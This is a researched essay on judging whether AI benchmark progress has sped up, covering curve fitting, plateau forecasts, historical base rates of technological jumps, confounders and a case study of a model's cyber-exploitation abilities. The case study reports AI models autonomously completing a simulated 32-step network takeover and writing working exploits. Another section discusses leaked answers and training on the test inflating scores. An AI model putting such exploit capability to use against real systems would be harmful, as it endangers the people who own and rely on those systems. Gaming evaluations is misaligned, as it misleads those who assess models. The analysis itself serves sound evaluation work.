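In expanding-window validation, an analyst would fit each curve to months 0 to 12 of the invented series and use it to forecast months 15 and 18. The analyst would then add month 15 to the data, refit the curves and forecast months 18 and 21, and so on to the end of the series. The best curve has the smallest average forecast error. Epoch AI decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on forecasts up to six months ahead, a compromise between forecasting usefully far ahead and working with the short history available.

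It compared eight candidates. Three used straight lines: a single line, a line that could have one break, and two independent lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five were curves that get steeper over time, from a very gentle one to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. None of the five could flatten out, so the comparison did not include a gradual slowdown.

Epoch AI applied all eight to four measures of ability:

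- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index from the WeirdML benchmark

On the first three measures, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up compared with a straight line from 2023 onward. The pair of independent lines described the data best overall. The reasoning models' line started higher and rose about two to three times as fast, so there was both a level shift and a slope change. But several of the steepening curves also did well on individual measures, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine an exact rate of growth.

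Two further checks support the result. Epoch AI repeated the comparison after removing each score in turn, to see whether the ranking of the curves depended on a single model. It also prepared the data in four ways. One version drew a straight line between successive records, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. Another used only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including those that set no record. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

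Still, three measures out of four is weaker support than it sounds, because the mathematics index and the ECI share several benchmarks and all the measures test many of the same models. The three that sped up also lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. This makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries many solutions and learns from those that succeed. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

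### Where the pace did not change

On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on working under such limits. But WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it might not show a change of pace even if there was one.

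The best scores on the 18 ADeLe scales, which rate a question's difficulty on separate skills, also rose in a straight line for nearly every group of skills, with a possible exception for attention and scanning. The Volume scale is logarithmic in human working time, so its straight-line trend means that task length has grown at a constant exponential rate. METR's horizon also measures human working time, but its growth rate seems to have risen in 2024.

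The ADeLe result is weaker evidence than Epoch AI's because it comes from fitting only straight lines and then looking for bends by eye. A straight line can fit well even when the pace has changed. If the invented series rose by 1 point a month for 18 months and then by 2 points a month for the next 18, a single straight line would still explain about 97% of the variation. ADeLe's scores are also least reliable for the strongest models, where a recent acceleration would appear.

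The tests without a break also give models less access to tools. ADeLe allows none and WeirdML restricts them, whereas METR's tasks let a model use a computer to work through a long problem step by step. Progress may therefore have sped up mainly in long technical work with tools, with less change in answering individual questions. That would fit all of these results, but nobody has tested it by running the same models on the same tasks with and without tools over the whole period.

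### Did reasoning models cause the break?

Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the change in 2024. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, every model that raised the record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The researchers also forecast the following year's progress from the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, just before the first of these models came out. They chose that date because it was the least favourable for a forecast, and the result was slightly too low.

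The timing doesn't fit perfectly, however. Epoch AI's 90% range for the date of the break in the ECI ends on 19 August 2024, but OpenAI didn't release o1-preview, the first reasoning model, until 12 September. Taken literally, this would mean the change came before its supposed cause.

One explanation is that the search required the two lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a level shift as well as a faster pace, as the April 2026 study found, a search that allows no gap would put the break too early, as it does in the invented series. Another is that the record was already rising quickly. In the scores Epoch AI used for its search, the record rose from 126.6 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 132.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in May, and neither was a reasoning model. At the earlier pace, it would have risen by about 2 points in those three months instead of almost 6. The scores are uncertain,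 with an interval from 125 to 134 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so this early rise may be partly chance.

Even if the date were certain, it would be hard to say which part of the change in method mattered. Epoch AI points out that, within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, they let models use more computing power on each answer, and the models began to write out their reasoning. Comparing reasoning with non-reasoning models doesn't separate the effects of these changes. The split also couldn't have helped with forecasting before September 2024, because there were no reasoning models to fit a second line to.

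### The case for a plateau

Reasoning models could also have produced a burst of progress that soon fades. Ge, Bastani and Bastani made this case in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025. An S-curve grows almost exponentially at first, starts to slow at an inflection point, and levels off at a ceiling. Their fit put the inflection point in the past, on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had placed it far in the future.

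Ge and colleagues' curve had a much lower average squared error than METR's exponential one, 27 against 340, but they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They fitted their curve by minimising errors in minutes, which gives nearly all the weight to the latest models, and then compared the two curves in minutes as well. METR's method minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss from 10 minutes to 11 counts as much as one from 100 to 110.

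They also proposed a more detailed model that multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for the added effect of reasoning. Growth in the first curve began to slow in November 2024, and growth in the second was due to start slowing in June 2026. In this account, progress looked exponential for so long because reasoning took over just as gains in basic ability were slowing, and the horizon will level off unless something new takes over from reasoning.

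Later models show that the simple S-curve with an inflection point in June 2025 was wrong. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and the best horizons around June 2025 were 90 to 110 minutes, so the ceiling should be roughly 200 minutes. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 well above that, at 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 95% interval began at 1 hour 49 minutes, so that model alone could not refute the curve. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in the same month as the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and its interval began at 5.3 hours. Its score comes from METR's revised task list, which raised GPT-5's horizon by about half. If the ceiling rises in the same proportion, it is just over five hours, still slightly below the bottom of the interval. Globaia, a website that charts METR's results, lists a horizon of roughly 17 hours by April 2026.

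The two-part model is harder to check because its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026. Since then, the time horizon has become a poor test of the model, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. Other measures show no plateau. GPT-5, from August 2025, has a fixed score of 150 on the ECI, and Epoch AI's record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 implies a rise of about 19 points a year. That is faster than the 15.5 points a year Epoch AI estimated for the period after the 2024 break, although the index's method has since changed.

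Data from inside one company also suggest an acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal results up to October 2026 and estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different analysis choices, all of which showed an acceleration.

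The time horizon is a separate measure and could in principle level off while these two rise, but that would be surprising because it closely followed a combined capability score in the past. The plateau forecast also assumes no new breakthrough. If progress continues, the forecast's defenders can say that something new has taken over from reasoning, and there is no agreed way to check. However, Ge and colleagues presented the plateau to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not as a firm prediction. That criticism doesn't depend on whether their own curve was right.

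### Why curves that fit equally well diverge

The criticism applies to steepening curves as much as to flattening ones. Three curves can pass through the first 18 months of the invented series with almost no difference between them:

| Month | Steady: 100 + t | Steepening: 100 + 0.8t + t²/90 | Flattening: 100 + 1.2t − t²/90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 109 | 108.1 | 109.9 |
| 18 | 118 | 118 | 118 |
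| 36 | 136 | 143.2 | 128.8 |
| 54 | 154 | 175.6 | 132.4 |

During the first 18 months, neither curved path is more than 0.9 points from the straight line. If scores scatter by 1 or 2 points, seven releases aren't enough to tell which path is right. By month 54 the two curved paths are 43 points apart, and the flattening one has stopped rising. The term that separates them grows with the square of time, so it is small within the data and large beyond them. More releases within the same 18 months would help a little, but a longer series would help much more.

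Real horizon data are even more ambiguous. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis from 2026, fitted four shapes to results from METR's revised task list: a straight line, two kinds of curve that could steepen, and one that levels off. It modelled ability on a scale where a straight line means the horizon grows exponentially. All four shapes fitted about equally well. The table gives the average date on which each one reaches a horizon of a month or of 125 years of human work.

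| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic curve | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power-law curve | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The shapes that keep rising give dates for one month of work that differ by ten months, and dates for 125 years that differ by more than two and a half years. Each date is also uncertain. The straight line's 95% interval for 125 years, for example, runs from June 2031 to October 2033. These intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human working times as exactly known.

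None of the four shapes includes a sudden break, and the data start too late to show much of the 2024 break. When the reanalysis added METR's older results, the earlier models produced a visible kink that a single smooth trend fit poorly. A forecaster then has to choose between a long series that contains a change of pace and a shorter one that doesn't determine the shape. The reanalysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The estimated date barely differed from the analyst's starting assumption, so the scores contained almost no information about it.

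## Checking a suspected jump against base rates and other explanations

When several explanations fit the scores equally well, an analyst needs evidence from outside the series, such as the base rate of jumps (how often they occur in comparable technologies). If jumps are rare, most of the jumps that even a decent test flags will be false alarms. The analyst also has to rule out ordinary causes, such as a larger computing budget, that can make a score jump even when the model has improved at its usual pace.

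### How often past technologies jumped

For *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), AI Impacts searched for jumps in 38 trends from about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans, explosives and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It counted a record as a discontinuity if it came at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and as a large discontinuity if it came at least a hundred years ahead. It also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

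The researchers found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years. Only 14 were both large and robust, and those came from ten events:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, in 1858 and 1866
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
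- a superconductor discovered in 1987

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust jump.

Some of these jumps depend on the choice of measure, as jumps in AI do. Per unit of weight, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful over about a thousand years, and in 1945 the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. But they were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion. The 1858 telegraph cable was a huge advance for a message of 140 characters, but it was so slow that a ship would have delivered a text of more than about 1,400 words sooner. The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the steeper curve that warships had been following.

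The first transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can appear in a record as a sudden jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster every year since 1903, but they could not compete for the Atlantic record until their range reached about 1,600 miles. By then they were around four times as fast as the best liners. Grace describes a similar pattern for the intercontinental ballistic missile, and points out that anyone who saw rockets gaining speed faster than aeroplanes could plausibly have predicted that jump. A benchmark that gives no credit for partly finished tasks can also make steady progress look sudden.

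From this history, Grace gives an average probability for large, robust jumps of 0.1% per trend per year and 1.4% per new data point. In AI, the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index changes about every seven weeks, which makes roughly seven new records a year. At 1.4% per record, the chance of at least one such jump in a year would be about 9%, some ninety times the annual figure. Neither rate transfers well to AI, because both cover only jumps worth at least a century of progress, while the disputes about AI concern leads of a few months. Smaller jumps are presumably more common, but AI Impacts did not count any below ten years.

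Jumps were more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, against 0.7 for the other 22. Many of these features were not the product's main purpose, and builders could improve them by sacrificing other qualities. The Paris Gun shot far higher than any earlier weapon, but it was inaccurate and carried a small payload. By analogy, a jump on one narrow benchmark should surprise us less than a jump on a broad index.

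Jumps also often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, an analyst who has confirmed a level shift should also take a slope change more seriously.

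### Objections to the sample

AI Impacts deliberately looked for jumps, so its 32% is not an estimate of how often they occur in technology generally. According to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers chose cases from about ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities, without a formal procedure. They call the resulting set "heavily skewed" towards large jumps and treat their figures as a loose upper bound. They also followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it, a smaller error in the other direction.

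In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that was not compiled with jumps in mind. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He considered 12 of the 19 discontinuities big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. Assuming that a closer look would confirm a third of these 12, he estimated that about 10% of technologies have a large, robust jump at some point in their history.

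Sempere based these quick judgements mostly on each technology's Wikipedia article. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had already studied eight of the 50. Sempere had marked seven of those eight as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three of the seven. If the same share of all 12 of his big jumps were real, there would be about five in 50 technologies, which matches the 10% estimate, though it rests on very little data. Sempere raised the figure to 30% for AI but said he had no principled method for doing so.

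### The argument over whether AI should jump

Only two of AI Impacts' trends, computer chess and ImageNet, concern AI, and neither contains a jump of ten years or more. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic, have long argued over whether more advanced AI will progress as smoothly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano's position, set out in a 2018 essay, as the successor to one the economist Robin Hanson defended ten years earlier.

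Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because even that would be worth a lot of money. When many well-funded competitors look for improvements, they find the easy ones early, so progress comes from many small gains. He expects big jumps mainly in areas where few people have been working, because a newcomer with a large budget can make many overdue improvements at once.

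Christiano tested his view on one such case, the board game Go. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. The self-taught successor to DeepMind's program AlphaGo came out in 2017 and was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of trend. Christiano subtracted at least two years for the more powerful hardware it used during play, and he thought that ratings from self-play exaggerate differences at the top. His estimate rose from five or six years to probably ten, which would just qualify as a substantial discontinuity. He attributed the jump to how little anyone had spent on Go before DeepMind.

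Yudkowsky replies that a system with 95% of the technology often has far less than 95% of the effect. His example is a nuclear chain reaction. If each fission triggers 0.999 others on average, the reaction shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size after 10,000 rounds, but at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold. He expects something similar once AI systems can improve their own design. He also points out that chimpanzee and human brains are built in much the same way, yet human abilities that evolved for chipping flint and outwitting rivals were enough to build nuclear power plants.

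Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas companies are trying to make AI useful, so they will not overlook a cheap change that makes it far more useful. Yudkowsky considers this wishful and adds that people can find a precursor for almost any invention in hindsight, so precursors don't show that an invention's effects arrived gradually. According to *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, the main disagreement is whether early general AI will improve because existing systems move up their current curves or because new systems arrive on much steeper ones. Grace responds that a large improvement from one system to the next is what matters, not an abrupt improvement during a single system's training.

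Much of this debate is about the economy and about AI that does its own research, so benchmark histories can't settle it. They fit Christiano's picture of the years so far, in which several companies keep overtaking each other by small margins. But Yudkowsky's argument is about thresholds that AI hasn't reached, which wouldn't show up in past scores. The prior chance that a suspicious score reflects a jump depends on the field. It should be higher where developers had made little effort before, and lower on a test that every company has been trying to top for years.

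A sudden increase in spending is another reason to expect a jump. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as Microsoft's largest model from a few months earlier. In the discussion of Sempere's estimate, one commenter argued that GPT-3's skill at predicting text followed a known relation between model size and performance, so any jump would have come from spending rather than a new idea. The cause makes no difference to someone affected by the model, but it matters for forecasting, because a tenfold increase in spending is hard to repeat when the budget is already enormous, while a new idea may lead to others.

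### Researchers who stop at the record

Benchmark histories may also look smoother than the technical progress behind them. In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Greenblatt argues that researchers often work on a method only until it beats the record, because that is enough to publish. Greenblatt's example is batch normalisation, a 2015 technique that rescales the numbers inside a network during training. Removing it from later image classifiers would greatly harm their performance, but the paper that introduced it lowered the best ImageNet error rate only from 4.94% to 4.82%.

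If this is typical, a large advance first appears in the record as a small improvement, and later papers add the rest of its value gradually. The historical base rate for jumps would then be too low for settings where developers have reason to push a new method as far as it will go. A company about to sell a model probably has such a reason. The pattern has exceptions even on ImageNet, and Greenblatt names residual networks, which beat the record by a wide margin.

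Commenters raised two objections. One is that label errors leave little to gain when the error rate is already so low. That can't explain the small step in 2015, because a later model labelled more than 99% of the images correctly, so the error rate could still fall well below 4.94%. The other, stronger objection is that researchers who stop early add points to a curve but don't prevent a jump when someone finds a method that is far better from the start.

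### From an alarm to a probability

An analyst can combine the base rate and the result of a statistical test in one calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the series an analyst examines contain a real change of pace, and that the test catches 80% of real changes. This 10% is different from Sempere's, which covers the whole life of a technology. The test raises a false alarm in 38% of series without a change, the average that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found in its simulations.

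Out of 1,000 series, 100 contain a real change and the test catches 80 of them. The other 900 do not, and the test raises a false alarm in 342. That makes 422 alarms, of which 80 are genuine:

chance that an alarm is genuine = 80 ÷ 422 = 19%

The alarm roughly doubles the chance of a real change, from 10% to 19%, but it is still about four times as likely to be false as true. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since only 20 of the 578 series without one (3.5%) contain a change.

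The table shows how the answer varies with the prior chance and with the false-alarm rate, which ranged from 14% to 54% in the simulations. The test catches 80% of real changes in every case.

| Prior chance of a real change | 14% false alarms | 38% false alarms | 54% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 4% | 3% |
| 10% | 39% | 19% | 14% |
| 30% | 71% | 47% | 39% |

Two people with different priors can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same alarm. Someone who gave a change a 2% probability before the alarm should still think it very unlikely, while someone who started at 30% should now consider it about as likely as not.

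Each independent alarm multiplies the odds of a real jump by 80 ÷ 38, or about 2.1, so a second alarm raises the probability from 19% to 33% and a third raises it to 51%. But alarms from different AI benchmarks are rarely independent, because most benchmarks test the same models, so the true probabilities would be lower.

The 38% also covers only false alarms caused by random noise, because the simulations contained no leaked answers, new tools or changes in release policy. These can make scores rise abruptly in real data. A better statistical test would not help, because the change in the scores is genuine, so the analyst has to find out what caused it.

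### Release dates

A long wait between models produces a large step in the benchmark record even if progress is steady, but dividing the gain by the trend's pace corrects for that. Delays inside a company before release are harder to correct for. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release.

GPT-4's release delay made its lead look smaller. The model stood well above the trend in March 2023, and a chart that dated each model by when it was ready would show GPT-4 reaching the same score half a year earlier. If other models had shorter delays, its lead would grow by up to six months. Shortening the delay can make progress look faster than it is. If a company that used to hold models back for six months starts to release them after one, its public scores gain five months on the trend, though its research is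 no faster. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, that is almost 6 points.

Release dates may become less informative. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers were asked what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and 20% expected a public release. One thought companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models trained on its outputs. If companies kept such models internal, the public record would show slower progress than they had actually made, until a release or leak revealed the difference all at once.

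A model's "release" can mean several things. Users could try Kimi K3 online when the Chinese company Moonshot announced it in July 2026, but they could not download it until eleven days later, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) therefore recommends recording four dates for each model: announcement, online access, availability for download, and actual use by a given group. To check a suspected jump, the analyst should redraw the chart with the same kind of date for every model and, where companies disclose it, the date the model was ready internally.

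### Computing budgets at test time

Many models score higher when they use more computing power on each answer. By Christiano's reading of DeepMind's figures, the AlphaGo version that first beat a professional was four to five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier. A stone is the unit of handicap in Go, and programs had been gaining about one a year, so AlphaGo was at most a year ahead of trend. One of those stones came from greater computing power during play, and without it the lead disappears. Subtracting the whole stone may overcorrect slightly, because faster computers had also contributed to the earlier trend.

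Unequal reasoning budgets can also hide progress. Claude Opus 4 came out three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in the scores behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* it is only 0.04 units ahead, less than a month of progress at the usual pace. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score was obtained with a limit of 64,000 reasoning tokens, while Opus 4's limit was 16,000. We don't know how much Opus 4 would have gained from the larger limit.

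Running both models at several budgets shows how much of a gain comes from the new model and how much from spending more. Suppose an old model scores 50% at $1 per task and 66% at $100, while a new model scores 58% and 74%. Comparing the old model at $1 with the new one at $100 gives a gain of 24 points. At equal budgets the gain is only 8 points, and the other 16 could have been achieved by spending $100 per task on the old model. Budgets for finding software bugs had grown before the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview, and that dispute also involves two versions of the model.

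### Better tools

Metaculus's forecasting contests suggest that the software around a model can matter as much as the model. Large collections of scores mix different setups. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, warns that its results from outside sources generally don't use the same surrounding software for every model.

An analyst can separate the two effects by testing the old and new models with both the old and new tools. The numbers here are invented:

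| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 52% |
| New model | 46% | 66% |

The published comparison would be 40% against 66%, a gain of 26 points. The new tools alone account for 12 of these points and the new model alone for 6. The remaining 8 appear only when the two are combined, perhaps because the old model can't use the tools well. It would be as wrong to attribute those 8 points to the tools alone as to credit the model with all 26.

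This test needs the old model, which the company may have withdrawn. Developers usually design new tools around the newest model, so a fair comparison also requires trying to adapt the tools to the old one. Otherwise, the top right cell will be too low and the new model's contribution will look too large.

### Leaked answers and training for the test

If a benchmark's questions and answers are on the internet, they may be in a model's training data. Suppose a model would answer 60% of the questions correctly without having memorised any answers, but it has memorised a random tenth of them. It then scores 64%, which puts it four months ahead of trend on a test where scores rise by 1 point a month. A developer can produce a similar effect without any leak by training the model on many tasks of the same type.

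Recalculating the score without the public questions can help show whether a leak caused the jump. When METR did this, Claude Opus 4.6 lost far more of its time horizon than other models did. A leak would produce that pattern, but METR judged the gain to be real. A gap between scores on public and private questions is therefore a reason to investigate, and it is stronger evidence of a leak if the two sets are similar in subject and difficulty.

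A suspected jump can also be checked against the model's results on other benchmarks. The S-curve that links benchmarks predicts a model's score on each one from its general ability. If a model scores 90% where its ability predicts 73%, and matches the prediction on other tests, something about that test suits it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats Claude Sonnet 4.5's higher-than-predicted score on software repair as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on programming. Such a score could come from leaked answers or from a real speciality. Telling which requires new questions of the same kind, which would remove an advantage due to memorised answers but leave a real one.

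Keeping questions secret should help, though there is little evidence on how much. Akhtar and colleagues found that secrecy made little difference to saturation, but they had only eight private benchmarks to compare with 52 public ones. Saturation is also an indirect sign of whether secrecy helps, because a secret test can saturate simply because models become good at it.

### Faulty questions

Errors in the answer key hide jumps at the top of the scale. On MMLU, for example, they cap the score at about 93%. With a ceiling of c, the S-curve becomes:

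score = c × σ(α(C − D))

A model that scores 92% on a test with α = 1 has an ability 2.4 units above the test's difficulty if there is no ceiling, and 4.5 units above it if the ceiling c is 93%. An analyst who ignores that ceiling underestimates the model's ability by about 2 units, and the error is largest for the best models. The correction is very uncertain, though, because a ceiling of 94% would put the model only 3.8 units above the test's difficulty.

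Repairs to a benchmark can also create a false jump. If the testers remove broken questions between two model releases, the second model takes an easier test. The analyst should score both models on the repaired version.

One way to find faulty questions without reviewing every question is to have a specialist check the answer key wherever the strongest models from different companies all give the same "wrong" answer. This doesn't catch every error, and models trained on similar text can share a mistake, so the specialist should check the key before seeing the models' answers.

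### Benchmarks that happened to move

People notice a benchmark when its scores jump, and they rarely write about the ones that stay on trend. Suppose an analyst applied the test with a 38% false-alarm rate to four unrelated benchmarks on which nothing had changed. The test would produce 1.5 false alarms on average, and an analyst who reported only the benchmarks with alarms would have an 85% chance of having at least one to report.

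Epoch AI's study of four measures avoided this by including WeirdML, the only one that didn't show acceleration. Without WeirdML, readers would have had no sign that the acceleration might be limited to some kinds of work.

Selection bias can begin before anyone looks at results. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that people design benchmarks in response to existing models. A new test is useful if current models partly fail it, and researchers tend to abandon tests that are far too hard or too easy, so the benchmarks in use at any time are likely to be those on which scores are about to rise quickly. Older tests and those that at first seemed hopelessly hard would give a fairer picture.

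A famous advance may also show no jump in the data. AI Impacts examined penicillin as a likely source of a jump but found none in US syphilis deaths, which began their fastest fall slightly before doctors could have used the drug widely.

### A checklist in order of cost

The first three steps take about an hour with published data, and the last may take months. An analyst can stop once one step accounts for the whole lead, unless a high-stakes decision depends on the answer.

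1. Work out how large a step the trend predicts for the time since the last record, and use the same kind of release date for every model.
2. List all the benchmarks on which both the old and the new model have scores, and count how many stayed on trend.
3. Compare the suspicious score with the one that the model's general ability predicts.
4. Recalculate the lead without the public questions, then without the few tasks that contribute most to it.
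5. Have a specialist check the questions that all the strongest models get wrong.
6. Run the old model again with the new model's budget and tools, and the new model with the old ones.
7. Commission new questions of the same kind and difficulty, keep them private, and test both models on them.

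## A disputed jump: cybersecurity in April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is a good model to try these checks on, because several groups looked at it within weeks of each other and disagreed about whether it was a jump. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. An Anthropic post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is code or data that takes advantage of a software flaw, for example to run an attacker's commands. Anthropic expected other models to gain this ability and wanted defenders to have a head start. Because the post comes from Anthropic, it isn't independent support for the claim that Mythos Preview was the first.

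Anthropic claimed a leap in two skills, finding flaws and exploiting them. The evidence for the second is much better than for the first.

### Seven months ahead, or three, or thirteen

For its June 2026 review, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a cyber version of the ECI. Most measure how well a model exploits flaws, and only one is explicitly about defence. Scores on this index had risen in a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

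Neither interval includes zero, so both models were very probably ahead of trend, though how far ahead is much less certain. The intervals overlap between 3 and 5 months, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that the models were equally far ahead. Part of the uncertainty in both intervals comes from the trend line, and an error there would move both models in the same direction.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from the ExploitBench and ExploitGym benchmarks, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, and a set of financial programs that Anthropic had compiled. Because different groups built these tests, a quirk in one of them is unlikely to explain the whole lead. Epoch AI had to guess the maximum possible score on ExploitGym, since some of its 898 flaws can't be exploited in the required way. Epoch AI assumed 65% and found that any maximum of 50% or more gave a similar result.

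The lead may not be specific to hacking. On Anthropic's general index, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of earlier Claude models, which is within the range of 3 to 13 months for cybersecurity. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK institute increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. If that is right, forecasters should watch the general index as closely as the cyber one.

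### Two versions of one model

The best-known test in the dispute was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

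A few weeks later, GPT-5.5 finished the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had expected rivals to need 6 to 18 months to catch up. Willison (2026) noted that the institute had found GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, comparable to Mythos. To readers of these reports, Anthropic seemed to have restricted an unexceptional model.

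But the institute had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. The Glasswing partners had a stronger one, which the institute later got access to. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the stronger version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also solved a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, where every other model had failed. The people who called the two models equal had therefore read their evidence correctly, but that evidence came from the early version.

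Ten attempts are also very few. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good, a gap as large as 6 against 3 would turn up by chance more than a third of the time. Even the original headline result is weak evidence. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were equally good and shared three successes in twenty attempts, all three would go to Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The average number of steps is more informative because every attempt contributes to it. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis for policymakers, Opus 4.6's best attempt reached 22 steps, the average for the early Mythos Preview.

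Saturation also made the models look alike. On the institute's six longest tasks outside the network simulations, the newer Mythos Preview always succeeded, and GPT-5.5 always succeeded on five of them. Epoch AI found that many of the benchmarks people first used to compare the two had the same problem, and the gap only became clear once harder benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym were available.

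### Exploiting flaws

The case for a jump in exploitation is strong, partly because it holds under different scoring rules. ExploitGym gives credit only for a complete exploit, while ExploitBench gives credit for each of 16 levels of progress on a flaw. Mythos Preview made a big gain on both. In The Last Ones, the number of completed attacks and the average number of steps completed also rose.

Wiblin's *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* cites a direct comparison on one version of Firefox. Opus 4.6 produced 2 fully working exploits, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Counting finished exploits exaggerates the difference in underlying skill, for the same reason that a ten-step task does. But the difference in cost can't explain the gap in exploits. IAPS estimates that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6. If the two models had the same number of attempts,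 giving Opus 4.6 five times as many would raise its total to only about 10.

None of this shows how the model would do against a well-defended target. The institute's two networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attacker started with network access. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, said in April that the model could break into almost any computer on Earth. He later withdrew the claim as overstated, though he still thought AI had become a very big deal for cybersecurity.

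### Finding flaws

The most dramatic chart in the dispute is Epoch AI's count of the high-severity and critical security flaws that 21 notable organisations publicly recorded. The count was 2.42 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.62 times the baseline in May. Both figures will probably rise, since flaws often enter the public record some time after their discovery.

This is not good evidence of a jump, because the organisations searched harder in spring 2026 than in 2025. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme. Many copies of a model can search different parts of a program at the same time, so spending more uncovers more flaws even if the model stays the same. If the number of flaws found grows in proportion to spending, a budget 3.6 times as large would account for the whole rise in May. No one has published a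 comparison with an older model run on the same code with the same budget.

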